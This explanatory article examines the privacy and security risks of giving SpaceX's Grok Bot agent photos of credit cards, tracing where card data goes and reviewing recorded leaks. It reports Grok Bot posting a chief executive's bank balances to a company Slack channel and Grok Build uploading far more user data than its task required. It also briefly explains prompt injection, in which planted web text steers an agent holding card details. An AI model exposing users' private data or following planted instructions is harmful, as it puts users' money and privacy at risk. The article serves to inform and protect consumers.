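# The Risks of Sending Credit Card Photos to Grok Bot, October 2026

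## The card photo, the flight booking and Musk's endorsement

Grok Bot is an AI agent from SpaceX, a program built on a language model that uses a web browser and other software to carry out tasks such as working through an inbox, filling in forms and buying things. In October 2026 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, posted on his social network X that users could shop with Grok Bot by sending it a photo of a credit card in the chat. A few days later an X user wrote that the bot had booked a flight after receiving such a photo. Musk replied that the method worked well and that SpaceX would fully compensate users if the bot got a purchase wrong or leaked their card details.

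Sending the bot a card photo can go wrong in two ways. The bot can buy the wrong thing, such as a ticket for the wrong day, which the user will usually notice soon. Or someone else can get the card details and use them, perhaps months later, and nobody may ever find out where they leaked. A correct booking is some evidence that the bot buys the right thing but almost no evidence that the card details are safe, yet Musk's reply offered reassurance on both.

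### The posts, from August to October 2026

Musk had made a similar pledge before the one in October. On 26 August, about two weeks after Grok Bot's launch, he replied to Teslaconomics, an X account whose owner was thinking of letting the bot into a bank account, where it could pay bills, make transfers, keep an eye on spending and point out suspicious charges. Musk encouraged the owner to go ahead and added, "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole," according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise* (2026).

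On 10 October, Musk told people who wanted to buy something to "just take a picture of your credit card" and put it into the chat. Grok Bot would then search the internet for the best deal and order the item. Landymore (2026) gives the full post in *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers to Let Grok Control Their Credit*, on the news site Futurism. The ID number of each X post encodes the time of posting, which for this one was about 21:05 UTC. It was already the morning of 11 October in China, which explains why 凤凰网's *马斯克称给信用卡拍照就能用Grok购物* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Phoenix, dates the advice a day later.

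Musk did not say which card to use, whether to set a spending limit, or what to do with the photo afterwards. He also left the choice of shop to the bot. A user who follows his advice shares the card details before knowing which shop will receive them, and gives the bot more freedom than a user who sends it to one named airline.

Musk followed up about a LEGO order within about eleven hours. After another user remarked that Amazon was starting to block Grok, Musk replied, according to 凤凰网, that Grok would find another way to complete the purchase and had just bought him LEGO directly from LEGO's site. His screenshot showed his instruction to research the most fun LEGO Star Wars kits for young children and order them. It also showed details of the order, which strangers quickly tried to exploit. Landymore took the screenshot as proof that the bot could use a credit card, but quotes no step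 at which Musk sends a photo. The order is therefore decent evidence that Grok Bot could get through a large retailer's checkout, but weak evidence about the photo method.

RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), from a Spanish-language technology site, gives the fullest description of the flight booking. The user wrote that the airline's website was confusing, that the bot had saved a lot of time, and that it had needed only a photo of a credit card. A Brazilian article, Jornal 24 Horas' *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026), quotes the user in Portuguese translation as saying that the whole process was really easy and that the bot did all of it once it had the picture.

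Neither article names the user, the airline, the route or the fare, or sets out the steps the bot took. The articles may not be independent of each other. Jornal 24 Horas credits Business Insider, while RedUSERS cites no source, but their details overlap closely, so it is safest to count them as one account. The date is also slightly uncertain. RedUSERS says the user posted on Thursday, which was 15 October, but Musk's reply works out to 05:57 UTC that day, when it was still Wednesday evening in California, so the original post could easily date from the 14th.

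The traveller may have been XFreeze, an account whose post on the episode is featured by the news aggregator Digg. The two articles refer only to a user, and the evidence does not settle whether it was XFreeze. The traveller's identity matters because Pocket Democracy (2026), a personal blog relaying a Washington Post investigation, describes XFreeze as Musk's most engaged amplifier on X. If XFreeze took the flight, the story comes from a habitual promoter of Musk's products, but if the account only passed the story on, the traveller could be anyone, including an ordinary customer with nothing to gain.

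Musk replied, "This works well." In the same post, which Jornal 24 Horas reproduces, he promised that SpaceX "will make you whole" if the bot got a purchase wrong or leaked the user's card, and said such failures had "never happened yet".

Musk's promise leaves unclear what counts as a mistake or a leak, and what making someone whole would cover. If a user asks for a cheap flight on Friday and the bot buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday, the cause could be the bot's mistake or a vague instruction. If the bot enters the card details at a shop it chose and thieves later rob the shop's database, it is unclear whether Grok Bot has leaked the card. Making someone whole could mean refunding only the fare, or also compensating them for a missed wedding. Jornal 24 Horas notes that Musk gave no limits and did not address money that thieves take using leaked details, and it found no such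 policy in Grok's terms of use. RedUSERS reports that SpaceX had not confirmed the pledge when asked. SpaceX's written policy makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, so the legal force of the promise is uncertain at best.

Musk's October promise is also narrower than his August one. In August he offered to cover the user if the bot "messes up", without specifying what kind of mistake. In October he named a bad purchase and a leaked card. A user whose bot sends a bank statement to the wrong person could appeal to the August promise, though Musk made it to somebody else. The October promise would be harder to apply to that case.

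On 7 October, a week before Musk wrote "never happened yet", Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that Grok Bot had exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending to colleagues. Balances are not card numbers, so Musk's remark may well have been true as he phrased it, but a reader would have been wrong to take it to mean that the bot had never exposed financial information.

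### What Grok Bot is

SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI company, makes Grok Bot. It was formerly called xAI and SpaceXAI, and still publishes under the xAI name. Grok Bot uses the sign-in system and privacy modes of Cursor, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* describes Cursor as a coding company that SpaceX acquired soon after going public. Someone who sends a card photo to Grok Bot is therefore relying on account settings under the Cursor brand.

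SpaceXSI launched the product on 11 August 2026. xAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), presented it as a team of always-on agents that sign in to the tools a person already uses, complete whole jobs and come back only when something needs approval. The company had built it as an internal prototype, and its staff were using it for sales outreach, marketing campaigns and office operations. Consumer shopping was not the main pitch. At first, only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium could use it. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that it had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, although Musk called the cost of serving them unsustainably high compared with revenue. It is unknown how many of those users have ever sent it a picture of a card.

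Grok Bot is a different product from the Grok chatbot inside X, which mostly answers questions. Grok Bot comes with a computer, according to *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, a software developer's guide (Copes, 2026). Each user gets one Linux machine in the cloud, which SpaceXSI manages and which keeps its files and browser sessions between tasks. The user then creates one or more Bots, each with its own name, job and memory. The Bots all work on that one machine. They have separate screens, so several can work at once, but they share files, browser cookies, signed-in accounts and the credentials that command-line tools use.

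This sharing is probably the most important fact about the design for anyone protecting a card. Someone might create one Bot for shopping and another for reading email, to keep the email Bot from accessing the card. Copes warns that this separation does not work, because a second Bot has access to any credentials already on the machine. If the card photo, or a note containing the card's digits, is saved there, every Bot the user owns can in principle open it.

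The bot books a flight through the airline's website, much as a person would. It opens the site in the browser on the cloud computer, reads the page, chooses an action such as typing a city or opening the calendar, then checks the result and chooses the next action. At the payment page, it has to convert the card photo to text and enter the digits in the form. Because the airline needs no special arrangement with SpaceXSI, the method can work on a site whose owner has never heard of Grok Bot, but it can also break whenever the site changes.

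Some steps still go to the human. SpaceXSI's user guide, xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, lists them:

- single sign-on or a passkey
- a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to keep programs out, when the bot cannot get past it
- an approval on another device, or a QR code
- a bank card verification
- any site that explicitly requires a human

In each case the user opens the cloud computer, takes control, completes the blocked step and tells the Bot to carry on. Neither article mentions such an interruption in the traveller's story. The bank may not have asked for anything, or the traveller may have approved the payment on a phone and not thought it worth mentioning.

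The bot must have had other information, because a card photo doesn't show travel dates or a destination, and airlines generally ask for contact details and often a date of birth. The bot must have got these from the chat, its memory of earlier conversations, or an airline account that was already signed in. "All it needed was a photo" probably refers only to the payment.

The same guide tells users never to paste passwords or one-time codes into ordinary chat. Secrets such as API keys, which let one program use another, go in a masked field that keeps them out of the chat and hides them from the Bot. A user who follows Musk's advice sends a card number, and quite possibly its security code, through the ordinary chat that his company's guide rules out for passwords.

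### What a card photo contains, and how a card payment works

The front of a typical card shows the card number, the holder's name and the expiry date. The number usually has sixteen digits. The first six or eight identify the bank that issued the card, most of the rest identify the account, and the last is a check digit. To test a number, a payment form starts with the digit beside the check digit and doubles every second digit moving left, subtracting nine from any result above nine. It then adds up all the digits, including those it didn't double, and checks that the total is divisible by ten. A single misread digit always makes this test fail, so if the bot reads a blurred 3 as an 8, the form is likely to show an error message rather than charge a stranger's account.

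Shops ask for a card's security code as a sign that the buyer is holding the card. Most cards have a three-digit code on the back, while American Express prints four digits on the front. Many newer cards show the number, expiry date and code on the same side, so one photo captures all three. If an older card has the code on the back, a photo of the front leaves it out, and a bot filling in a form that requires the code would have to ask for it or for a second photo. The traveller mentioned a single photo and did not say what it showed.

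When a customer presses "pay", the airline's site sends the card details and the amount to the airline's payment processor. The processor passes the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks that the account is open, that the expiry date and security code match, that there is enough credit, and that the purchase does not look too unusual. It answers within seconds. If it approves the purchase, it sets the money aside and transfers it later.

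Banks sometimes run two further checks. In the United States, Britain and Canada, the bank can compare the billing address with the one on file. It may also ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase in its app or with a one-time code, through a system called 3-D Secure. European and British rules require this kind of confirmation for many online payments, while American law largely leaves the decision to banks and merchants. Booking with a card photo will therefore go more smoothly where fewer checks apply, but a thief with the same photo would also face fewer obstacles there.

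None of the basic checks establishes who is typing. If the number, date and code are correct, the bank infers that the cardholder is present. That inference was reasonable while the code existed only on the card itself, but anyone with a photograph of the card can pass the same checks.

The card details used to book the flight will also work at other shops until the card expires or the bank blocks it. This is the main difference between a card photo and payment methods that limit where or how often a number works. Grok Bot supports at least one alternative, Stripe Link, which Copes covers in the same guide, so users can have the bot shop for them without photographing a card.

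Sending a photo of a card has some drawbacks that typing the number doesn't. The photo normally stays in the phone's library, and in any online backup the phone makes, long after the purchase. The card number is also harder to remove from stored messages and logs, because the software that does this often searches text for runs of digits and misses numbers in images unless it can read those too. Typing the number into the chat is still risky, but it leaves fewer copies.

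Giving card details to an AI agent adds the risk of prompt injection, which a person typing in the same details does not face. In this attack, someone plants text in a web page, email or file so that an agent follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model processes the user's request and the planted text as one stream and cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the user.

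When an agent books a flight on a single airline's website, as the traveller's did, it mostly reads text that the airline wrote. Under Musk's instructions, the agent already has the card when it starts searching the whole internet for the best price, and it reads product pages, reviews and advertisements from sellers the user has never heard of.

### How much weight one booking can bear

The traveller's claim is believable, because Grok Bot's documentation describes this kind of work and the LEGO order also supports it. If the user reported the events honestly, they are some evidence that an agent can take card details from a photo and buy a ticket with them.

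A post about a successful booking is weak evidence that the bot works well. People are more likely to post about a flight the bot booked than one it failed to book, and Musk chooses which posts he answers. With so many users, some success stories are almost certain. If a thousand people tried to book a flight in a week and nine in ten failed, a hundred would still have a success to share.

Deliberate tests give better evidence on failure rates. The consultancy Bain tried several kinds of AI tool on flight bookings and counted an attempt as successful if the tool merely reached the payment page of an airline or online travel agency. No single tool did this reliably, according to Bain's *Is the airline industry ready for agent led bookings*. Browser agents regularly got stuck on date pickers and fare selectors, sometimes looping for 10 to 20 minutes before sending the user to another site.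 CAPTCHAs, identity checks and expired sessions also stopped them. The test is undated and agents have been improving fast, so it is a poor guide to how often Grok Bot failed in October 2026. It is still useful for seeing where such bookings fail, though it covers only the steps before any card is involved.

In the video *I Tested If Grok Bot Could Book My Flights*, debbie.codes tested Grok Bot on flights and concluded that it came closest to a great experience but was "just missing the part at the end". This anecdote, from someone who clearly liked the product, fits poorly with the traveller's, but both can be true because airline sites differ and the bot may have changed between the two attempts. Airline sites are also changing. In November, United began restricting AI agents from booking flights (Campbell, 2026, *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*).

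The traveller could not know whether the card details had leaked. A customer can see that a ticket has arrived, but not whether the picture is still in the chat history, whether the bot saved a copy on the cloud computer, or who at SpaceXSI could open it. The post also appeared soon after the purchase, and thieves may hold card numbers for weeks or months before using or selling them.

Musk was better placed than the traveller to say that no card had leaked, but he did not explain how SpaceX would find out about a leak. Grok Bot had been on the market for about nine weeks. Banks often trace stolen card numbers by looking for a shop where many of the victims had paid. They would have trouble tracing a leak to Grok Bot this way, because card statements show the businesses the bot pays, such as LEGO or an airline. The bank's records might contain nothing to connect the theft with Grok Bot, and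 the customer might never think to report it to SpaceX.

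## Where the card data goes, according to the product's documents

SpaceXSI's and Cursor's guides and terms make it possible to trace most of the route a card photo takes after a user sends it to Grok Bot, although neither company describes that case specifically. The documents describe some steps, others follow from how this kind of agent has to work, and a few remain unknown.

Guides and terms are evidence of how the companies intend the product to behave, but it can behave differently in practice. Grok Build, a sister product for coding, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data in a test whose task needed only 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk then promised to delete everything users had uploaded. The episode is a good reason not to treat a company's description of its own product as proof, though it does not show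 that Grok Bot also collects too much.

### From the phone to the airline's website

The photo goes first to Cursor. According to *Grok Bot security*, SpaceXSI's guide for companies deciding whether to allow the product, the desktop and mobile apps send each request to Cursor's servers. From there, prompts go to the companies that run the AI models, and work such as browsing happens on the user's cloud computer, which is in the United States. The guide covers business accounts and requests in general, so applying it to a consumer's photo is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the photo is part of the request.

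Some photos may also pass through X. Users can talk to their Bots in Grok Bot's own app or in X Chat, X's messaging service, according to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*. Musk told people to put the picture into the chat but did not specify which chat. A user who picked X Chat would presumably leave a copy with X, which has its own terms.

Next, a model has to read the card, since the bot has no other obvious way to get the digits. SpaceXSI doesn't document this step for photos, but the model almost certainly receives the whole picture, including anything the booking doesn't need, such as a second card at the edge of the frame.

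The model probably receives the card details many times. A language model has no memory between calls, so an agent normally resends the conversation each time it chooses an action, and booking a flight can take dozens of actions. Agents also take screenshots to check their work, so the model may receive the digits again in a picture of the payment form. Auto Review, the separate model that checks the bot's actions before they run, could also receive them, because typing in the card number is one of those actions. All this is inference from how agents generally work. SpaceXSI may remove old images from the conversation or blank out card fields in screenshots, but its page on approvals and privacy doesn't mention either step.

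Finally, the bot types the digits into the airline's form. SpaceXSI documents that Bots fill in web pages through the browser on the cloud computer. Their ability to do so from a photo is an inference, which the traveller's story supports. The airline and its payment processor then have the card details, as they would after any online purchase. Sending a photo therefore adds Cursor, at least one model provider and a cloud computer that keeps its files to the usual chain.

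### Could Claude or another outside model receive the photo?

On 7 October, three days before he recommended sending card photos, Musk announced that Grok Bot would start using the best model for each task, including rivals' models. He named Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno, but did not specify which tasks would go to which model (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Of the three, only Claude has an obvious use in booking a flight, because it can read images and operate a browser. The traveller's photo could therefore have gone to a Claude model, though no evidence shows that it did.

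Grok Bot chooses which AI model reads a user's card. Users cannot choose the model themselves or find out which one was used, because SpaceXSI does not show it in the app or in the usage records. The choice can change from one request to the next, so a single booking could in principle send the same card to two AI companies. The main limit is that every provider must be on the list of sub-processors, the outside firms that may process customers' data.

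SpaceXSI states in its security guide that model providers do not keep prompts or outputs, under their agreements with Cursor. However, if a provider's abuse and safety filters flag data, the provider may store it for investigation. SpaceXSI does not list what these filters look for. A filter aimed at fraud could conceivably flag a photo of a payment card, though there is no evidence of this happening.

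The promise may also depend on Privacy Mode, a setting in the user's Cursor account. Elsewhere in the same guide, SpaceXSI writes that providers don't retain data "with Privacy Mode on". It is unclear what happens to a consumer's photo when the setting is off. Zero-retention agreements can also change. Axios reports that Anthropic began keeping user data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though it had such agreements with several business customers. Musk named a different Claude model, so that policy may never have applied to Grok Bot.

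An outside provider's copy of the photo is probably less of a worry than the copies Cursor keeps. The provider is supposed to discard the photo after processing it, whereas Grok Bot cannot run without storing data.

### What stays behind after the booking

Cursor has a strict setting, Legacy Privacy Mode, under which it stores nothing. The November version of SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* states that Grok Bot does not support this setting. A user therefore cannot have the bot read a card, buy a ticket and keep no record.

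The photo is most likely to remain in the chat history. SpaceXSI stores conversations outside the cloud computer, according to its *Use the computer and apps*. The document doesn't specify how SpaceXSI stores attached pictures, but the same conversation appears on all of a user's devices, so the photo presumably stays with the messages around it.

It is unknown whether a copy also ends up on the cloud computer. The bot might save the picture as a file to work on it, or write the digits in a note for later. Section 4 of Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* allows for either, since Grok Bot may retain customer data, files, browser sessions, credentials and memory in a lasting cloud environment. Customer data includes anything the user submits, including a card photo. Under the same section, Bots belonging to one user may share that environment and "must not be treated as separate security boundaries".

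The main risk from this sharing is within one person's account, if the isolation between users works as described. Each user gets a separate virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and memory, and one user cannot reach another's machine, according to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*. At work, though, a Bot that a colleague set up and shared usually runs on the user's own virtual machine while the user chats with it, so it may be running where a card is saved.

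A Bot with access to the user's email can also read one-time codes that websites send there, so the same machine may have access to both the card details and the code meant to protect them. Many banks send their codes by text message or through an app instead, and SpaceXSI wants the user to take over for bank checks.

The digits could also end up in the Bot's memory, where it keeps preferences and summaries of earlier work. Auto Review does not check what a Bot writes to its memory, according to SpaceXSI, so it wouldn't stop a Bot from saving a card number there. It is worth asking the Bot what it remembers, although the answer comes from the same model and may be incomplete.

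The card data may also be in the browser, which keeps anything saved in it for the next task. If the bot saved the card in the browser or ticked the airline's box for storing it, the user's other Bots might be able to pay with it without seeing the photo. It is unclear from the traveller's post whether either happened.

Deleting a file is not enough to remove all this. SpaceXSI advises users to remove sensitive temporary files when the work is finished. But it also keeps a durable copy of the computer's synced data and restores from that copy when the computer reopens, so "synced files usually come back", according to its user guide. This is meant to protect against accidental loss, but a card photo deleted on purpose may also return, so the user has reason to reopen the computer later and check. The Reset button does not wipe the computer either, because it builds a new one from the last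 saved data, including files and logins.

Deleting the Bot removes its conversation from the app, but files and logins on the shared computer may remain. What Cursor keeps on its own servers depends on its terms. The only full removal SpaceXSI describes for an individual is deleting the entire Cursor account, after which it promises to remove all data within 30 days. The user would then lose every Bot and chat, and any coding history in Cursor.

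Even then, some data might remain. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, says in its Slack app directory listing that it makes exceptions to deletion for legal obligations and for compelling interests such as fraud prevention. It wrote the listing for its Slack app before Grok Bot existed, so the exceptions may not apply to Grok Bot in exactly the same way. Cursor also makes daily encrypted backups of its central systems, and SpaceXSI doesn't specify whether these include chat images or how long they are kept.

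A user who regrets sending a photo would probably do better to ask the bank for a new card number, which makes the remaining copies nearly useless to a thief, wherever they are stored.

### Training and access by staff

The privacy settings in the user's Cursor account determine whether SpaceXSI or Cursor may train models on the photo. In August, yu-iskw asked in the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account* whether xAI's privacy policy applied to Grok Bot. Another member, mohitjain, replied that Cursor's settings applied instead, and that with Privacy Mode on, neither Cursor nor any model provider, including xAI, would train on Grok Bot data. The thread does not show whether mohitjain works for Cursor, but the answer is consistent with SpaceXSI's guide.

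Many consumers may never have looked at that setting. Someone who comes to Grok Bot from X or the Grok chatbot might not know that they have a Cursor account with its own privacy settings. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* says that when Cursor's servers cannot verify a team or enterprise customer's setting, they treat the data as off limits for training. The guide does not make clear whether new consumer accounts start with Privacy Mode on.

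Opting out of training with Privacy Mode does not delete the stored chat or its photo, or stop employees from opening the photo. For a card number, storage is probably a bigger concern than training. A model is unlikely to memorise sixteen digits from a single picture, but anyone who gets into the stored chats could read the number.

The user guide and the approvals page leave three important points open:

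- how long Cursor keeps an image in a chat that the user has not deleted
- whether any software finds and blanks out card numbers in stored images
- which employees or contractors can open a user's chat, and under what conditions

SpaceXSI refers readers to Cursor's privacy policy and security page for the contractual details. Anysphere's statement in Slack's directory promises encryption and "least-privilege access controls", which give staff only the access their jobs require. Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but it does little against an employee whose job includes reading support cases. Anysphere's certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, also covers Grok Bot. The certificate is evidence that auditors have examined how the company manages such risks, but it does not show what happens to a card photo.

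Enterprise customers get two tools that might help, but neither is available to a consumer who follows Musk's advice. Enterprises can switch on a log of what their Bots do. Cursor designed the log to count screenshots without saving them and to leave out typed text, so card digits should not appear in it. They can also route every model request through their own security server, which could refuse any request that contains a card number.

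### Which terms cover a consumer's chats?

SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) gives the company a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, publish and distribute what users submit, "for any purpose". Under the same terms, SpaceXSI queues content for deletion when a user asks, which may take up to 30 days. Both clauses would matter a great deal to someone who had sent a card photo, but only if the terms apply to Grok Bot.

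Most of the evidence points to Cursor's terms instead. Users sign in to Grok Bot with a Cursor account, and SpaceXSI refers them to Cursor's terms on retention and account deletion. Cursor's Grok Bot Terms supplement the customer's existing agreement for the service and do not change which company the customer has a contract with. They cover individuals using Grok Bot on their own behalf, although much of the wording is plainly meant for businesses.

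However, some evidence suggests that the consumer terms cover Grok Bot. They apply to Grok, Grokipedia and SpaceXSI's "other services for individuals", a phrase broad enough to include Grok Bot. They also have a passage about agents that act for users and deal with financial institutions. On 12 October, two or three days before the traveller's post, SpaceXSI introduced The X Subscription, which puts Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium on one plan. The consumer terms refer customers on the bundled plans to separate subscription terms.

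Cursor's agreement and the Grok Bot Terms probably cover the chats of someone using Grok Bot through a Cursor account. The consumer terms alone are therefore not enough to conclude that SpaceXSI can publish that person's card photo, or that it will delete the photo within 30 days of a request. It is less certain which terms cover customers on the bundled plan. The version of the consumer terms with these clauses dates from 27 October, after the flight booking, so an earlier version was in force when the traveller sent the photo. The 30-day promise for people who delete their whole Cursor account comes from Grok Bot's FAQ and does not depend on the consumer terms.

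### The security page in October and in November

SpaceXSI's written advice on payment details changed in the weeks after the booking. An archived copy of its *Approvals, security, and privacy* from 23 October, thirteen days after Musk's post, has a section headed "Enter passwords and verification codes yourself". It warns users not to send a password or one-time code in ordinary chat. For passwords, security codes, CAPTCHAs and "payment confirmations", the Bot is supposed to hand control of the computer to the user. This copy does not mention Vault, and its chat warning does not cover card numbers.

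"Payment confirmations" could mean the bank's own check, such as a code or an approval in an app, or the final click that spends the money. If it means the final click, SpaceXSI expected the user to make it. The traveller reported that the bot did everything once it had the picture, which fits the first meaning better. An archived copy of SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* from 25 October has similar wording: the Bot may ask the user to take over for "a payment or identity check".

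By 23 November, the section on the security page had a new heading, "Keep passwords and payment details out of the chat". Below it, SpaceXSI explains that Bots can use logins and cards the user has saved in Vault. When the user is chatting in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can read a saved card's number and security code, which it needs to fill in the payment page. The Bot does not need separate approval each time it uses the card, but the user still takes over when the bank wants to verify the card.

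The new heading mentions "payment details", which almost certainly includes a photo of a card, but the instructions below it are narrower. The sentence that forbids sending things in chat lists passwords, one-time codes and API keys, but not card numbers. Judging by the October copies, Musk's advice did not break any explicit rule about card numbers, though it was hard to reconcile with the warning about passwords. It now contradicts the heading on his company's security page.

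Neither version explains the change. The October copies of the two SpaceXSI guides do not mention Vault, so it may not have been available to the traveller. The earliest copy of a Grok Bot guide to mention Vault is Cursor's page for teams, from 31 October.

### Photo, Vault and Secure Form

SpaceXSI now offers two ways to give Grok Bot a card without sending a picture. A user can save the card in Vault or type it into a Secure Form, which the bot shows when it reaches the payment page. The methods differ in which card data reaches the model and which data remains afterwards.

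| Method | What the model sees | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Photo in the chat | Almost certainly everything in the picture | Probably the photo in the chat history, for an unknown time, and perhaps copies on the cloud computer |
| Card saved in Vault | The number and security code, in chats in the Grok Bot app | The saved card, until the user removes it |
| Secure Form, without saving the card | None of the values the user types, according to SpaceXSI | No card in Vault; whether anything remains elsewhere is unknown |

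The companies' guides differ on whether the Bot sees card details stored in Vault. According to Cursor's copy from 31 October, the Bot fills in cards from Vault without seeing the values. SpaceXSI's security FAQ, updated on 12 November, gives the same account. The approvals page of 23 November and the main security guide both describe the Bot as seeing the card number and security code. The product may have changed, or the older pages may have been wrong. The later account deserves more weight because it is more specific and less flattering to the company, so it is safer to assume that the model sees the card.

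Vault still has advantages over a photo. The card is stored in a known location, the user can remove it in the settings, and no picture needs to stay in the chat. These advantages would be smaller if the digits could end up in the stored conversation after the model has seen them, and SpaceXSI does not explain whether they can.

Vault also makes accidental spending easier, because a saved card is ready for any checkout with no separate approval. A user who sends a photo chooses to do so for a particular purchase, although the Bot may be able to use the card again later. Users can write a rule that makes the Bot ask before every purchase, and SpaceXSI says such a rule always stops a matching action. But for people who want to approve each payment, SpaceXSI recommends not saving the card at all.

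According to the documents, a Secure Form exposes the least card data. The user types the card details into the form, the software puts them into the airline's page, and the model does not see them. The user has to leave the "Securely save to Bot's vault" box unticked, since ticking it turns the card into a Vault card. SpaceXSI's approvals page doesn't explain how the digits stay hidden once they are on the airline's page. Many payment pages display the card number as the customer types it, so an agent that takes a screenshot to check the form would capture the number unless something covers it first.

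## Leaks and accidental disclosures already on record

In October 2026, Grok Bot posted a user's bank balances in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. That same month, Musk, another Grok Bot user, published details of his own LEGO order on X. Neither case exposed a full card number, but the first shows how the bot could leak one without an attacker.

### Shane Mac's bank balances

Shane Mac, a technology investor and chief executive of the software company XMTP Labs, wrote on X on 6 October that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in the company's Slack "last Thursday" (1 October). The message went out under his name and detailed his expenses, according to the posts quoted in Tangermann's *Man Says He Was Mortified* (2026).

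Mac also published screenshots of his chat with Grok Bot afterwards. He told the bot it had posted his checking account in the "company exec channel", and the bot replied that it was checking the Exec Team channel and would delete the message if it was still up. The message, a "monthly financial audit", covered the home gym Mac was building in a barn, down to the septic tank drains, and "card paydowns", presumably payments towards credit card debt.

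It is unclear how many colleagues saw the audit. Ancell describes the data as leaking across the company Slack, but Mac's chat suggests it went to a channel for executives, which may have had only a few members. Deleting the message would not have helped if someone had already read it or received it as a phone notification.

Mac gave this account himself, and it is believable because he had screenshots and the story embarrassed him. The bot's apology adds little evidence because the bot accepted blame before checking the channel. RedUSERS includes no explanation from SpaceX.

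The press gives two causes. Ancell points to agents sharing one cloud computer, while RedUSERS reports that the Bot confused two Slack channels with similar names. Both could be true. The shared computer could explain how a Bot that posts in the company's Slack got Mac's bank data, and the channel mix-up explains why it sent the data to his colleagues.

The confusion over names is probably the more important cause. Sharing a computer does not by itself send data to anyone, and a single Bot with access to both the bank data and Slack could have made the same mistake. The data may not have come from the shared computer. According to SpaceXSI, connected apps belong to the whole account, so all of a user's Bots can use them, but the app logins stay on Cursor's servers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) reports that on 26 September,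 five days before the leak, Musk promoted a new way to link bank, card and investment accounts to Grok Bot. Ancell says Mac had connected the bot to his bank account, but it is unclear whether he used this feature.

According to SpaceXSI's guide, the Slack app posts as the user who connected it, which is why the message appeared under Mac's name. The app can post only in channels where that user can post, but this limit could not prevent the mistake because Mac could post in the executives' channel. The limit also gives less protection to a chief executive than to a junior employee, who can usually post in fewer channels.

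When a user gives a Bot an email address, SpaceXSI holds any email the user did not directly ask for in the chat as a draft until the user presses Send. If the monthly audit was a scheduled job, a similar rule for Slack would have given Mac a chance to notice the wrong channel. SpaceXSI's description of the Slack app does not include such a rule.

A Bot that has read a card photo could make the same mistake by copying the digits into an expense report and posting it in the wrong channel. Mac's colleagues could not spend money with his bank balance, but they, or anyone who later broke into the company's Slack, could spend it with a card number, expiry date and security code. A linked bank account usually provides balances and transactions without the full card number, so a user who sends a card photo probably gives the Bot more dangerous information than Mac did.

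### Musk's LEGO order

On 11 October, Musk posted his screenshot of the LEGO order on X. He had more than 240 million followers, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES*. The order came to $241.34, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026). Landymore reports that the screenshot also showed the order number, Musk's email address and the last four digits of his card. Four days later, Marquis (2026) also described the email address and the four digits in *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App*.

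IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Shows Off Grok's Online Shopping Skills* (2026), published on the morning of 12 October, identified the address in the screenshot as Musk's home. That afternoon, IBTimes UK reported Musk's reply that the address was not his home and that his security team used it.

Strangers tried to use the details within hours. An X user called Enderman posted screenshots that appeared to show LEGO's customer service bot cancelling the order. Musk insisted that the order still stood. Another user claimed to have restored it, ordered 400 more of the same product and changed the delivery address. Landymore does not vouch for any of this, and screenshots are easy to fake. If the pranks worked, the strangers needed only an order number and an email address, not the card, to interfere with a purchase.

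The last four digits of a card number are not much use for buying things, and shops routinely print them on receipts. If a thief also guesses which bank issued a 16-digit card, and so knows the first eight digits, the four missing digits have 10,000 possible combinations. The check digit rules out all but 1,000 of those, and the thief still needs the expiry date and usually the security code. The last four digits may be more useful for impersonating the cardholder, because some companies ask for them to confirm a caller's identity.

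Musk published these order details himself. He had placed the order, and the bot showed him the details much as a shop does in a confirmation email. The episode is therefore not evidence that Grok Bot leaks data, unlike Mac's, in which the bot itself did the publishing.

It is still a warning for people who send card photos. Musk and the traveller both posted about purchases that pleased them, and others will do the same. If the chat contains a photo of a card, someone who carelessly posts a screenshot of it could reveal the whole number and possibly the security code.

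### The Grok Build leaks

A much larger leak at SpaceXSI came to light in November, but it involved Grok Build, a coding product that lets people create apps by describing them. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) attributes the leak to a flaw that affected thousands of users, including SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Claroc, which discovered the problem, found more than 35,000 apps that anyone could open without signing in. The apps later went offline.

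These apps were separate from Grok Bot's chats, so the leak is not evidence that any card photo got out. But if SpaceXSI overlooked the exposure of its own data, it could also overlook the exposure of a customer's card.

Grok Build used to upload too much, which may have come closer to exposing card details. Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* quotes a user who ran the tool in a home directory and saw it upload documents, photos and a password manager's database. Many people keep their card details in a password manager, but these databases are normally encrypted, and the files went to the company's own cloud storage, not to the public.

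### Had a card leak "never happened yet"?

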